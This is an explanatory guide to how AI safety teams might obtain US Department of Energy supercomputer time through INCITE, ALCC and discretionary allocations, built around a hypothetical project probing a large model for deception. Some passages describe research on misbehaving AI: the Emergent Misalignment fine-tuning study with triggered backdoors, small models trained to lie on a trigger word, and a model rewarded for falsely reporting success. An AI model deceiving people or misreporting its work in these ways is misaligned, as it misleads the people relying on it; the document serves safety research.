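# Can exploratory AI safety projects get time on US Department of Energy supercomputers? INCITE, ALCC and director's discretionary allocations

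## What are these programs, and what would an AI safety team want from them?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns some of the fastest computers in the world and lets outside scientists use them, free of charge if they publish what they find. Researchers apply for an allocation, which is a grant of computing time to a named project on a named machine for a fixed period. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) and ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, named after DOE's office of Advanced Scientific Computing Research) are annual competitions for this time. The computing centers also make smaller awards at any time of year, called discretionary allocations, from a reserve that each center's director controls.

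Past winners have simulated supernovae, protein folding, turbulent flow and the climate. AI safety researchers could use the same supercomputers for a different kind of work, in which they can't predict what they will be running months later. Little published work addresses whether the programs allow for this, so much of the answer here is inferred from their rules and award lists.

### The machines, and what a winner gets

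The largest computers that DOE opens to general science are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs Frontier, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs Aurora. Both machines are "exascale", meaning they can do at least a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. Frontier ranks third and Aurora fourth on the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

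Each center is a DOE "user facility", which the DOE Office of Science defines as a federally sponsored research facility that is open to all interested users, regardless of nationality or employer, and allocates its resources by merit review. The facility charges no fee if users intend to publish their results in the open literature, and it recovers the full cost of proprietary work. It also must not compete with a capability that private companies already offer. Cloud companies rent out GPUs (the processors on which most AI models run) by the hour, so a safety team should expect someone to ask why it doesn't rent them. This is an inference, since the condition applies to the facility as a whole and DOE does not say how it applies to a single project.

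A supercomputer is a large number of servers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network. A Frontier node has one 64-core CPU and four AMD MI250X accelerators. Each accelerator contains two graphics chips, so a programmer can treat the node as eight GPUs with 64 GB of fast memory each, or 512 GB in all, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. That guide lists 9,408 nodes, while the more recent *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, by Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, lists 9,856.

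The centers give out time in node-hours, so a job that runs on 100 nodes for ten hours uses 1,000 node-hours. Aurora's nodes have Intel GPUs and differ from Frontier's in speed and memory, so each machine has its own node-hours, and a project cannot move hours between them. Neither machine has Nvidia GPUs. This matters more to AI researchers than to most users, because much of their software appeared on Nvidia hardware first, and they may have to adapt it before they can run anything.

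An allocation comes with no money. INCITE grants only computer time and data storage, and applicants are ineligible unless they can show that they already have everything else the work requires, including salaries. ALCC also provides no funding and requires every project to have approved funding from another source, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. Still, Berrill and colleagues estimate that the average INCITE award is worth several million dollars.

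INCITE (2024) also promises every winning project a consultant from the center's staff, usually someone with a doctorate, who supports four or five projects at once. Oak Ridge calls these consultants liaisons and Argonne calls them catalysts. For a small team that has never run on more than a few dozen GPUs, a consultant may be nearly as valuable as the computing time.

### How DOE divides the time

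INCITE gets up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, ALCC gets 10% to 30%, and the directors keep about 10%. Berrill and colleagues report how many node-hours INCITE awarded for 2026, and the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimates what ALCC can award between July 2026 and June 2027. The discretionary figures in the table are calculated as one tenth of the total that INCITE's 60% implies.

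| Route | Share of time | Frontier, node-hours a year | Aurora, node-hours a year | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | up to 60% | 37 million | 29.3 million | a committee from the two centers |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% | 20 million | 16 million | program managers and ASCR leaders at DOE |
| Discretionary | about 10% | about 6 million | about 5 million | each center's own management |

The rows cover different twelve-month periods, so adding them gives only a rough total. Even the smallest pool, six million node-hours a year on Frontier, is large by academic standards. At eight GPUs per node, that is nearly 50 million GPU-hours, though many projects share it.

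The routes also differ in purpose. INCITE supports very large campaigns in any field of science, and applicants need no link to DOE's mission. ALCC supports projects of interest to DOE: high-risk, high-reward work in areas close to its mission, responses to national emergencies, and efforts to bring new kinds of researchers onto the machines. Discretionary time goes mostly to teams preparing for one of the competitions and to projects the center considers strategic. Both competitions welcome AI work in principle. The ALCC call lists AI among the approaches its projects use, alongside simulation and data analysis, and INCITE encourages applicants to point out any substantial AI component.

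Lux, a newer machine at Oak Ridge, looks like a better match for AI research. It opened to scientific users in November 2026 and has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, as described in TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). But most of its time seems to be committed already. About half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year will support the Genesis Mission, the federal program for AI in science, and the rest will be available to AMD, which shared the cost, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Neither INCITE's 2027 round nor ALCC's 2026–2027 round offers Lux, though ALCC does offer two smaller machines, Polaris at Argonne and Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Argonne also takes part in the NAIRR Pilot, a separate program supported by DOE, the National Science Foundation and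 private partners that gives AI researchers computing time, as ALCF notes in its guide to allocations.

### Conditions on every route

Whichever program a team uses, its institution must first sign an agreement. Oak Ridge requires a user agreement with every institution that has a participant in the project, so a collaboration between a university and a nonprofit needs two. The lead researcher also signs an agreement, and each team member applies for an account. A large university may well have a user agreement on file already, but a small nonprofit probably doesn't, so its lawyers will need to review one.

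The second condition is that results be published. Use is free because the results are supposed to become public, and INCITE expects its users to publish in peer-reviewed literature. A team that wants to keep its results private must sign a proprietary agreement and pay the full cost. ALCC is stricter and rejects any project that would require such an agreement, although it lets industrial partners do some proprietary work if they release a meaningful set of results and data. This is probably a small obstacle for safety researchers, since most of them already publish. Some leave out dangerous details, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, but they can still publish the rest.

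Under INCITE's rules, a project can also use proprietary inputs without counting as proprietary. If an AI company lent a team the parameters of an unreleased model, the team could in principle study them on Frontier at no charge, as long as it declared the parameters and published its findings.

Checks on the data could cause more trouble. At Oak Ridge, export-control staff review each project request to see whether the work will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data. INCITE applicants must identify such data in their proposals, including any in source code, inputs, outputs and later analysis. Berrill and colleagues list information that is not allowed on the machines at all: personally identifiable information, classified information, two categories of restricted nuclear information, and information about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

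Two common kinds of safety research may involve data on that list. Researchers who study how models treat real people often work from logs of real conversations, which are full of names and addresses. Others test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the test questions contain real technical detail, or if the model answers them correctly, the team may end up with forbidden information on a DOE disk. Berrill and colleagues do not discuss AI tests, so this too is inference, but a team planning such tests would be wise to ask before applying. A project on deception that uses made-up scenarios and a public model should have much less trouble.

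### Why exploratory safety work is hard to plan

AI safety researchers study whether models behave as people intend, and how to tell if they don't. Much of this work is exploratory, meaning that researchers choose later experiments based on early results.

Much of this work uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these and look for patterns that accompany a particular behavior. They might train a "probe", a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts whether the model's next statement will be false. They can also alter the activations and see whether the behavior changes. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not normally let customers record or alter activations, so the team has to run its own copy,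 with enough memory to hold the whole model.

A probe that seems to detect lying may be detecting something else, like an odd topic or a formal tone. To check, researchers train small models with planted faults, such as lying whenever a certain word appears in the prompt, and then test whether the probe detects those faults. This takes many short training runs, each on a modest number of GPUs.

A safety team might also want to test a model in bulk by running many thousands of prompts, varying the wording, and grading the answers. These runs are independent, so they make little use of the fast network that distinguishes a supercomputer from a warehouse of ordinary servers. In supercomputing, an ensemble is a large set of separate or loosely linked runs, and the programs have rules about when one qualifies for a leadership machine.

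*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 project by Jan Betley and colleagues, is a good example of how this research proceeds. The team further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or alarming answers about a fifth of the time. To test whether the insecure code itself was the cause, the team built another training set in which the user asks for insecure code for an innocent reason, such as a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. They also trained versions that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and they found a generally weaker effect in open-weight models.

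Probably no one could have listed those follow-up experiments, with the machine hours for each, before the first result came in. But Betley's team did not need a supercomputer, because they could train GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service and the open-weight models they used were small. A team has a case for using Frontier or Aurora only when it wants to look inside a model that is too big for the machines it already has.

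### The example project

In a hypothetical project of that sort, five researchers, some at a university and some at a nonprofit, want to find internal signs of deception in an open-weight model with one trillion parameters. They have a year, and they will use what they learn in the first three months to decide what to test in the remaining nine.

The team needs at least enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters take up 2,000 GB. Four Frontier nodes hold 2,048 GB, which leaves almost no working space, so one running copy needs five or six nodes. (Compressing the parameters to one byte each would halve their size.) That is far more hardware than a typical university lab has, but it is only about one two-thousandth of Frontier, and INCITE looks for work that can use at least a fifth of the machine.

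In the first three months, the team records the model's activations while it tells the truth, while it lies because the prompt told it to, and while it lies without instruction because the scenario rewards lying. They train a probe on the instructed lies and check whether it also detects the spontaneous ones. If it does, they will want to run a large campaign to test the probe on a very wide range of scenarios, with hundreds of copies of the model running at once.

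If the probe fails, the campaign is pointless. The team would go back to small models, train them to behave deceptively and try to work out what the probe had missed, which would take far fewer node-hours. The most likely outcome is probably that the probe works on some subjects and not on others, and the researchers don't yet know what they would do then.

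## What do INCITE's reviewers ask for?

INCITE has the most time to give and sets few limits on who may apply. It takes applications from any country and from universities, companies, national laboratories and government agencies. A researcher can apply alone. Applicants need no DOE grant, no DOE collaborator and no connection to DOE's mission. They name one principal investigator (PI), who is responsible for the project, and as many co-investigators as they like. The team in the example project would qualify if it already had money for salaries. Berrill and colleagues write that DOE must also approve every project, but they do not say on what grounds it might refuse one.

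Each proposal then goes through two reviews. A panel of scientists judges whether the research is worth doing. Computing experts, mostly from Oak Ridge and Argonne, judge whether the research needs the machine and whether the team is ready to use it. INCITE calls this second review the technical assessment (formerly the computational readiness review).

### The peer-review panel

INCITE used 109 scientific reviewers for its 2026 awards. Under INCITE's policies, one primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal, and the panel then meets in person to discuss, rate and rank all its proposals. At least half of the panelists are department heads, senior managers at other facilities, or fellows of a laboratory or scientific society. Typical panels cover fields like materials science, computational biology, engineering and chemistry.

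Berrill and colleagues write that INCITE can also send a proposal to a separate Data and AI panel "when appropriate". An AI safety proposal would probably go there, so some of its reviewers would know machine learning well, though others may never have heard of a probe for deception. Berrill and colleagues warn applicants not to assume that reviewers know their work, because proposals compete with others from very different fields. The application form lets applicants suggest reviewers, which should help a field as small as AI safety.

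INCITE publishes the questions that panelists answer about a new proposal. Panelists first assess merit by saying what important problem the project addresses, how it compares with other research in its field, and how likely a large allocation is to lead to a high-impact advance. A safety team could make a decent case that detecting deception is important, but it would have more trouble showing that the work needs a large allocation, because people also study deception in small models. The team would want evidence that large models behave differently. Betley's team did find a weaker effect in small open-weight models than in GPT-4o, although size is only one possible reason.

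Panelists next ask whether the concepts and analyses are developed well enough to lead to valid conclusions, whether the project uses the best available algorithms, and whether the milestones are clear. They then assess the researchers' qualifications, reputation and recent work, and whether everyone is already in place. Berrill and colleagues don't consider a team ready if it is still waiting to hire a postdoc.

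Finally, panelists judge each team's case for needing "petascale and/or exascale" computing and its estimate of the node-hours required. A petascale computer performs a million billion operations a second, a thousandth of exascale, so part of this wording dates from older computers. Teams that ask for two or three years must also set clear milestones for each year.

The panel sums up its view in one of four ratings:

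- **Excellent:** The project answers a key question or opens a new area of research. Its method is well developed, its milestones are clearly defined, and its team consists of top experts.
- **Very Good:** The project could make significant progress on a key question. Its milestones are clearly defined and its method is sufficiently developed, but "further modification or exploration of new techniques may be required".
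- **Good:** The project would have a moderate impact. Its method and milestones are adequate but not ideal, and the team still has to scale up its runs.
- **Poor:** The project would add little, its plan has gaps, or its team lacks expertise. The work would fit another system better.

A team can get the second-highest rating, "Very Good", while admitting that it may have to invent some of its methods along the way, but it still needs clearly defined milestones. INCITE doesn't explain how much exploration it has in mind. The natural reading is that a team may be unsure how to reach a result but should know which result it is after. Trying several kinds of probe on the same model would fit that reading, while replacing the main experiment with a different one would be harder to reconcile with it.

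### The technical assessment

At least one reviewer from each center does a technical assessment of every proposal and can send the PI questions if something is vague. INCITE very likely uses its 2027 technical questionnaire for new proposals as well as renewals. INCITE files it with the renewal documents, but the heading reads "INCITE Proposal" and the questions fit a new project. By contrast, INCITE (2026) labels the peer-review form for renewals as a renewal form, and it has questions about milestones the project has already met. INCITE (2025) used the same technical questions and ratings a year earlier.

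Reviewers start with why the project needs a leadership machine. They choose one or more of these descriptions and explain their choice:

- capability computing, meaning production runs that use 20% or more of the system
- data-intensive computing or another nontraditional use
- a specific architectural requirement, such as large memory, GPUs or the file system
- other

Production runs are the ones that yield the research results, as opposed to tests. On Frontier, 20% of the system is about 1,970 nodes, with nearly 7,900 MI250X accelerators. If one copy of the trillion-parameter model takes six nodes, the example team would have to run about 330 copies at once. The 20% need not be processing power, however. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* also count a large share of the memory, the network or the disk. (INCITE has a separate rule about the smallest request it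 will normally consider, which happens to use the figure 20% as well.)

A project that falls short of 20% can argue that only these machines have the memory or storage it needs, or can produce an answer in a reasonable time. The memory argument looks weak for the example project, because its model would fit on eight of Lux's GPUs and use only 2,000 GB of Frontier's roughly 5 million GB of GPU memory.

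The reviewers then turn to the computational plan. They check that the team has explained its request clearly, estimated its time and storage reasonably, and linked both to milestones. They also check who is responsible for making the software run fast, whether that person has enough time for the job, and how long the project would need before it could start production runs. INCITE gives five possible ratings:

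| Rating | Need for INCITE's machines | Software | Plan | Time until it runs efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | work impossible without them | optimized and proven at scale on the requested machine | clear | none |
| Mostly Ready | work impossible without them | very likely to move over well | reasonably clear | within 1 month |
| Approaching Ready | work may be impossible without them | several minor problems | sufficiently clear | under 3 months |
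| Less Than Ready | work may not require them | significant problems | minor parts may be unclear | 6 months or more |
| Not Ready | not needed | can't run efficiently at scale, with no plans to scale up | unclear, or too little data to judge | none given |

No rating covers a project that needs between three and six months. The full names of the bottom two ratings add "or Aspects Not Appropriate" and "or Not Appropriate", because they cover more than unfinished software. A team whose code works can still be rated "Not Ready" if it doesn't need the machine or has no clear plan.

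The months in the table are for getting software to run well, not for working out the science. A safety team with working software might need no preparation time and still not know what its later experiments will be. Reviewers would then have to decide whether its plan was "sufficiently clear", a term INCITE does not define.

### When many small runs count as a big one

A safety team is much more likely to run hundreds of copies of a model, each on its own prompts, than a single calculation that fills a fifth of Frontier. INCITE accepts such ensembles as capability computing if the volume of work is too large to finish in a reasonable time otherwise, and if the team has workflow software that launches the runs, tracks them and handles the results.

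INCITE will probably refuse a project if the team could split up the work and finish it on a smaller system within a reasonable time. It also won't count small jobs that a team has bundled together just to reach 20%. Berrill and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that an ensemble may qualify if it runs under one large job or a workflow manager and shares the center's parallel file system, but that millions of separate single-processor jobs that need only a local disk probably don't.

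This is a serious problem for bulk testing, because each copy of the model can run on its own anywhere with six suitable nodes. The team's best argument is that a smaller cluster would take too long. If the campaign takes three days with 330 copies, it would take 330 days with three, which might be all that a university cluster could fit. That is nearly all of the team's year. Reviewers might accept that this is too slow, but they might also ask whether the team needs so many prompts.

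INCITE defines a smaller system as one available through other allocation programs, and gives institutional and nationally funded machines as examples. It does not mention commercial clouds, so a team could reasonably argue that rented GPUs don't count, though a reviewer may still bring them up.

### What INCITE says about AI proposals

INCITE's reviewers are supposed to take into account that AI has been used on these machines for only a short time. Suggested topics for AI projects include deep learning, pattern recognition, uncertainty quantification (working out how far to trust a prediction) and hyperparameter optimization (searching for the best training settings). INCITE puts most weight on AI that leads to breakthroughs in science and engineering, and especially welcomes projects that combine AI with simulation.

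AI safety research is different because it studies the AI model itself. INCITE's guidance covers advances in data science methods that need a leadership machine, and the program accepts proposals in computer science. A project on the internal workings of large models could go under either heading. The list of topics doesn't exclude such a project, but it gives reviewers no reason to expect one. INCITE suggests that AI applicants consult DOE's *AI for Science* report when they explain the significance of their work.

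AI applicants also have some freedom in how they prove readiness. They can show how fully their program uses the GPUs, how much data it moves over the network, or how much power it draws. If they plan to train a model at very large scale, they must explain what scientific benefit the resulting improvement would bring. They must also describe the whole campaign, including where the training data comes from, how they will choose and validate models, and which software frameworks they need. Since AI projects may have unusual needs, INCITE encourages applicants to talk to the centers before applying.

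### What the proposal must prove

The main part of a proposal is a narrative of at most 15 pages. INCITE suggests about four pages on the significance of the research, six on objectives and milestones, and five on the technical case. It doesn't allow letters of support or web links to further information, so a team can't rely on an endorsement from a well-known AI company or a link to its earlier results. The team has to make its whole case in those pages, with a bibliography and short biographies at the end.

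In the technical part, the team describes its planned runs and shows how it calculated the node-hours. Berrill and colleagues suggest listing the number of exploratory runs, big runs and analysis runs, with the nodes and hours for each. Exploration is therefore a normal part of an INCITE plan, but the team has to say in advance how large it will be. In the INCITE (2025) template, applicants also state how fast they will use their time over the year and whether they expect peaks. The example team would use little time in the first quarter and then, if the probe worked, have a very large peak.

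A team must also justify any plan to keep more than one petabyte (a million GB) in temporary storage. Activations take up a lot of space. If a model has 60 layers and each layer produces 7,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), one token yields 840,000 bytes. A petabyte would then hold the activations for about 1.2 billion tokens. A team running hundreds of copies of the model would probably have to save only some layers, or analyze the activations as they appear and then discard them.

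The narrative must also include scaling data, which show how well the program performs as it uses more nodes. In a strong-scaling test, researchers run the same problem on more nodes and measure how much faster it runs. In a weak-scaling test, they increase the size of the problem along with the number of nodes and check whether the run time stays the same.

Weak scaling suits the example project, since ten times as many copies should process ten times as many prompts in the same time. Copies that never communicate will pass this test almost automatically, unless writing all their activations to the same file system slows them down. INCITE therefore wants the measurements to include reading and writing data.

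INCITE wants the measurements to come from the program that the team will use for its production runs, not from a related one. A team that cites someone else's measurements must explain why they apply. For an AI team, this means testing its own software for running the model and recording activations. Published speed figures for the same model on Nvidia GPUs would not be enough by themselves.

Applicants do not have to run their tests on the machine they are requesting, but INCITE strongly recommends it and suggests getting a small discretionary allocation to do so. For Frontier, the next best evidence is scaling data from another large GPU machine together with some results from an AMD GPU, ideally the MI250X. Without AMD results, a team can use data from a large GPU machine and estimate Frontier's performance from the specifications, as long as it explains the estimate. For Aurora, INCITE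 also accepts performance data from Nvidia's A100, which many AI researchers have used.

If a team still has software to write, it must say what it will build and when, how many node-hours that will take, how it will check the result, and which milestones depend on it. This requirement also covers adapting Nvidia-based tools to AMD or Intel hardware. According to Berrill and colleagues, INCITE's technical reviewers like to see software developers on a team, though the program doesn't require them.

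### The milestone table and "umbrella" proposals

Every proposal must include a milestone table, and INCITE won't review one without it. For each milestone, the team fills in:

- the machine and the number of node-hours
- the number of nodes in production runs
- temporary and archival storage, and how long the team needs each
- the software
- the tasks, including computing runs and data analysis
- dependencies on other milestones or on software development
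- start and completion dates

The example team could easily fill in its first milestone, which is to train and test the probe within three months. The second would be a large campaign that depends on the first. A dependency normally means that one piece of work has to wait for another, but here the team would have to explain that it may cancel the campaign and do something else. The template has no separate entry for an alternative, so the team would have to put it under tasks or dependencies, or describe it in the narrative.

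Berrill and colleagues report that reviewers have marked down proposals whose PI didn't seem to have a well-thought-out plan for using the allocation. The awards committee also uses the links between runs and milestones when it can't give a project all the time requested. Seeing what each block of node-hours is for helps the committee judge what a smaller award would still achieve.

INCITE discourages teams from listing many separate experiments in the hope that some will work out, if the experiments don't fit together. It defines an "umbrella" proposal as a collection of individual proposals on aspects of one scientific problem, with no clear connection between the investigators' activities or no use of the machines' unique capabilities. A proposal called "Making AI models safer", in which one researcher studies deception, another tests safeguards and a third trains small models, would face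 this objection.

INCITE prefers "community" proposals, in which a research community agrees on a strategy for a very large problem and helps carry it out. This may be hard for AI safety researchers, who often disagree about which methods are worth pursuing. INCITE also accepts individual projects, so a small team doesn't need the backing of its whole field, but it does need a management plan that shows how the project's parts fit together and who decides how to divide the computing time. The example project has one question and one chain of experiments, so it should be able to avoid being labeled an umbrella project.

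### How the awards committee decides

The awards committee consists of the directors and directors of science of the two computing centers, the INCITE manager and other senior managers. It starts from the peer-review panels' rankings and uses the technical assessments to check whether the top-ranked projects are ready for the machines they requested. INCITE calls potential impact the "predominant determinant" of awards. It gives the two reviews no fixed weights, but a project cannot win an award on a good technical assessment alone.

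This order mostly helps exploratory projects. A panel that finds the question important enough may forgive some uncertainty about method, and the committee will see the panel's ranking first. But a good rating does not guarantee time. In the 2026 round, INCITE judged 88% of proposals meritorious and accepted 46% of the new ones. A project with a slightly vague plan has to compete with others that have clear plans and also address important questions.

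The committee can also weigh other considerations. INCITE's December 2024 policies give one example, bringing in underrepresented communities. Berrill and colleagues' 2026 slides mention "additional considerations" without examples.

If a project looks promising but isn't ready, the centers may offer it a smaller preliminary award, usually of discretionary time, so that the team can learn the machine and revise its plan. Other unsuccessful applicants receive the reports from both reviews, but not their ratings or rankings. They can appeal procedural or clerical errors, but not the panel's scientific judgment. INCITE strongly discourages teams from submitting a proposal that another allocation program is considering.

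### The early career track

INCITE commits 10% of its computing time to an early career track for researchers who are within ten years of their PhD and have never led an INCITE project. For the 2027 round, OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) requires a PhD earned on or after December 31, 2016. AI safety is a young field, so many of its researchers should meet that condition. Those who never did a PhD apparently can't use the track, but they can still apply to INCITE in the ordinary way.

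Applicants choose the early career track on the application form and add a paragraph on how the project fits into their research plans for the next five years. Their proposals go through the same two reviews as the others, by the same standards, and panelists are told to judge them on merit alone. INCITE's management committee then considers the meritorious early career projects separately.

Berrill and colleagues report that 13 of the 37 early career applicants won in the 2026 round. Their success rate, about 35%, was lower than the 46% for new proposals as a whole. This doesn't show that the track hurts anyone's chances, since these applicants might have done even worse in the general competition. Reviewers rated 33 of the 37 proposals as having high or middling merit, and the winners received 16% of INCITE's time, above the promised 10%.

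## What does ALCC ask for, and who in DOE would sponsor safety research?

ALCC applicants need a connection to DOE's mission, which INCITE doesn't require. This is probably the hardest part of ALCC for an AI safety team. ALCC is less strict than INCITE in other ways. Applicants don't have to prove that their software runs well on thousands of nodes, and DOE intends the program partly for work that might fail.

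DOE began taking applications for the 2026–2027 round on November 17, 2025, as insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) reported. A year later, the ALCC website still described that round, and DOE did not seem to have issued a call for 2027–2028. Future applicants may want to check whether the rules have changed.

### What ALCC is for

ALCC's main aim is to support "high-risk, high-payoff" work in areas directly related to DOE's mission. The DOE Office of Science calls this work "simulations" in its FAQ, but in the call for proposals it uses the broader phrase "scientific campaigns", which suits a team that isn't simulating anything. DOE doesn't define high risk. The term surely covers a project whose team may not find what it is looking for, and the example team's probe might well fail. It is less clear whether it covers a team that can't yet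 say what it will do for nine months of the year.

ALCC also supports responses to national emergencies, but this won't help a safety team unless the government treats an AI failure as one.

The program's other aim is to broaden the community of researchers who can use leadership machines. This should help more, since probably few AI safety researchers have used a supercomputer. DOE's call joins the three aims with "or", which suggests that bringing in new users could be enough by itself. But DOE can reject a proposal without review if the research is unrelated to its mission, so a team probably has to show relevance first, and can then strengthen its case by pointing out that it is new to supercomputers.

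### Who reviews and who decides

Outside scientists judge the research, and computing experts from Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley assess the technical plan. DOE's research program managers also review the proposals, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*.

A working group then chooses the projects, based on the reviewers' comments and "agency/office priorities". Its members are the ALCC program manager, program managers from across DOE and the leaders of ASCR. Most of them fund research, whereas INCITE's awards committee consists mostly of people who run the computers. Some members of the ALCC group may already be waiting for the results of a particular fusion or climate simulation, and an AI safety proposal likewise needs a member who wants its results.

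The outside reviewers also start by explaining how the project supports DOE's mission, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Questions that Reviewers are expected to answer*, which appears to date from 2020. The aims listed there include energy security, scientific discovery, better user facilities and wider use of high-performance computing, but not AI. A safety team would have to argue that scientists now use AI as a research tool and need to know when it misleads them.

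Most of the remaining questions resemble INCITE's, but reviewers also ask what the project could accomplish with fewer hours. The example team has a good answer, because its first three months would produce a result even without the large campaign.

Reviewers then score the proposal from 1 to 6. A score of 5 or 6 requires a well-developed method. A score of 3 or 4 means "Recommend", and its description allows for exploring new techniques in the same words as INCITE's "Very Good" rating. Unlike INCITE's scale, ALCC's doesn't mention milestones.

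This is a little encouraging for exploratory work, but ALCC proposals still have to include a milestone table, and a middling score may not be enough to win. Applicants for the 2025–2026 round requested five times as much time as ALCC had, compared with three times for INCITE's 2025 round, according to the DOE Office of Science's fiscal year 2027 budget request for ASCR, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*.

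ALCC applicants can ask for anonymous copies of their reviewers' comments and scores after DOE makes its decisions. INCITE doesn't share the scores, so a team that expects to apply more than once would learn more from a rejection from ALCC.

### What goes into a proposal

An ALCC proposal looks much like an INCITE one, with a milestone table and the same 15-page limit on the narrative. Applicants can suggest one or two reviewers and name people they don't want as reviewers. They also answer questions about proprietary, export-controlled and private data.

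The biggest technical difference is that ALCC applicants do not have to demonstrate scalability, though DOE wants to see any evidence they have. They still have to describe their production runs, including the number of nodes and the time each run will take, and explain the benchmarking behind those figures. The example team could measure the time per prompt for one copy of its model on six Frontier nodes, then multiply by the number of prompts it wants to run. It would not need to show that 330 copies can run at once.

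DOE also doesn't mention a minimum share of the machine in the ALCC call, but it advises applicants to study each center's queueing policies, which affect how long jobs wait and how long they can run. In the INCITE call, the DOE Office of Science directs teams with small requests and a weak case for a leadership machine to ALCC or discretionary time. The example project may fit that description.

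ALCC has more formal funding requirements than INCITE. Applicants list their source of support, the award number and a contact, and they need funding for the whole period they request. A team can request up to three years, with a renewal application each year, but a safety group with a one-year grant should request only one year.

DOE may reject a proposal without scientific review on any of these grounds:

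- It is incomplete.
- It has no recognized source of funding.
- The research is unrelated to DOE's mission or research priority areas.
- The principal investigator does not belong to a recognized university, laboratory, agency or company.
- It asks for time on Frontier, Aurora, Polaris or Perlmutter's GPU nodes but won't use the GPUs.
- It breaks the user policies of the center that runs the machine.
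- It asks for more than the request limit on any machine.

The FAQ also lists a missing or unsuccessful pre-proposal, but DOE dropped the pre-proposal stage for 2026–2027, so this looks like a leftover.

Two of these grounds could surprise a safety team. DOE doesn't list nonprofits among the institutions a principal investigator may belong to. It may well accept a nonprofit research institute, but the example team can avoid the question by having one of its university members lead. DOE also doesn't define a "recognized" source of funding. A foundation grant probably qualifies, since the money need not come from DOE. A nonprofit funded by general donations may have more trouble with the form, because it has no award number or program manager to name.

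### Does a project need a sponsor in DOE?

DOE tells applicants in the call that "DOE sponsorship is not required", so researchers can apply without it. But in the FAQ, DOE warns that projects without input from the sponsor program "will not be competitive".

DOE tells ALCC applicants that it doesn't have to be funding their project. They must still identify the DOE office or research area to which the project is relevant, and give the name and email address of a "program manager/project sponsor". DOE warns that "program priority is part of the merit review", so a project without a program's support is likely to be rejected.

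It is unclear whose program that has to be. The application form puts the sponsor's contact details under "Funding", beside the award number, so if a private foundation pays for the project, its program officer seems the natural person to name. If so, a supportive foundation might be enough.

The stricter reading is more plausible because a foundation officer can't tell the working group what DOE's priorities are, and those priorities help decide the awards. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Now Open 2026-2027 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) CFP* says that ALCC projects "support DOE program office goals". ASCR's budget request describes the program as a path for "critical DOE mission applications". A safety team should therefore assume that it needs a DOE official to vouch for the work, even if someone else pays the salaries.

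DOE does not explain how it collects a sponsor's input. The simplest guess is that someone emails the person named on the form or asks a colleague on the working group. Either way, the team should talk to a program manager well before it applies, because an official who first hears of the project when DOE asks about it is unlikely to say much in its favor.

### Which offices might sponsor safety research?

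The FAQ lists ten research priority areas, each named after a DOE office. Six are programs in the Office of Science, including ASCR. The other four are energy efficiency and renewable energy, fossil energy and carbon management, nuclear energy, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop nuclear proliferation.

This list is out of date because DOE has since reorganized. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* counts three new offices under the department's under secretary for science. One is the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ), which seems like an obvious place to look for a sponsor, but it isn't on the list, so it's unclear whether an AIQ official can sponsor an ALCC project.

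The table lists the four offices whose plans come closest to AI safety. The amounts are AI funding requests for fiscal year 2027 from the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts*, a summary of spending on subjects that several offices share. They cover much more than testing or safety, and Congress can change them.

| Office | On ALCC's list | AI request | Closest work to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCR | yes | $119 million | methods to test and understand AI models for science |
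| NNSA | yes | $225 million | tests of whether AI could help an adversary build nuclear weapons |
| Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response | no | $18 million | countering hostile uses of AI, and an AI testbed |
| AIQ | no | $1.2 billion | none named |

None of the four mentions interpretability, the study of how models work internally, in its part of the summary. A team like the one in the example would have to find a broader description that covers its work.

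#### ASCR

ASCR is the best candidate to sponsor safety research. It runs ALCC, its leaders sit on the working group, and it funds computer science for its own sake. Its plans for 2027 include "methods to benchmark, verify, and validate emerging AI capabilities". In its budget request, ASCR also promises tools for "building and understanding foundation models useful for basic and applied science". Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks, and they include most of the open-weight models that safety researchers study.

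The example project aims to understand a foundation model, so it fits the first half of that phrase. The second half is harder to fit, because ASCR wants models that are useful for science. But the team could choose scenarios that involve scientific work. In one, the model might run a series of calculations for a chemist and be offered a reward for reporting success when the calculations have failed. The probe and the computing would stay the same, and the result would matter to anyone who lets AI models run experiments.

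ASCR has requested less money for the fields where such work would fit. Its 2027 request is $58.8 million for applied mathematics, down 22% from 2026, and $50.8 million for computer science, down 41%. ASCR attributes the cuts to consolidation and to moving some work into a department-wide AI initiative. Its total request for AI rises slightly, but a program manager in computer science may have less room for an unusual project.

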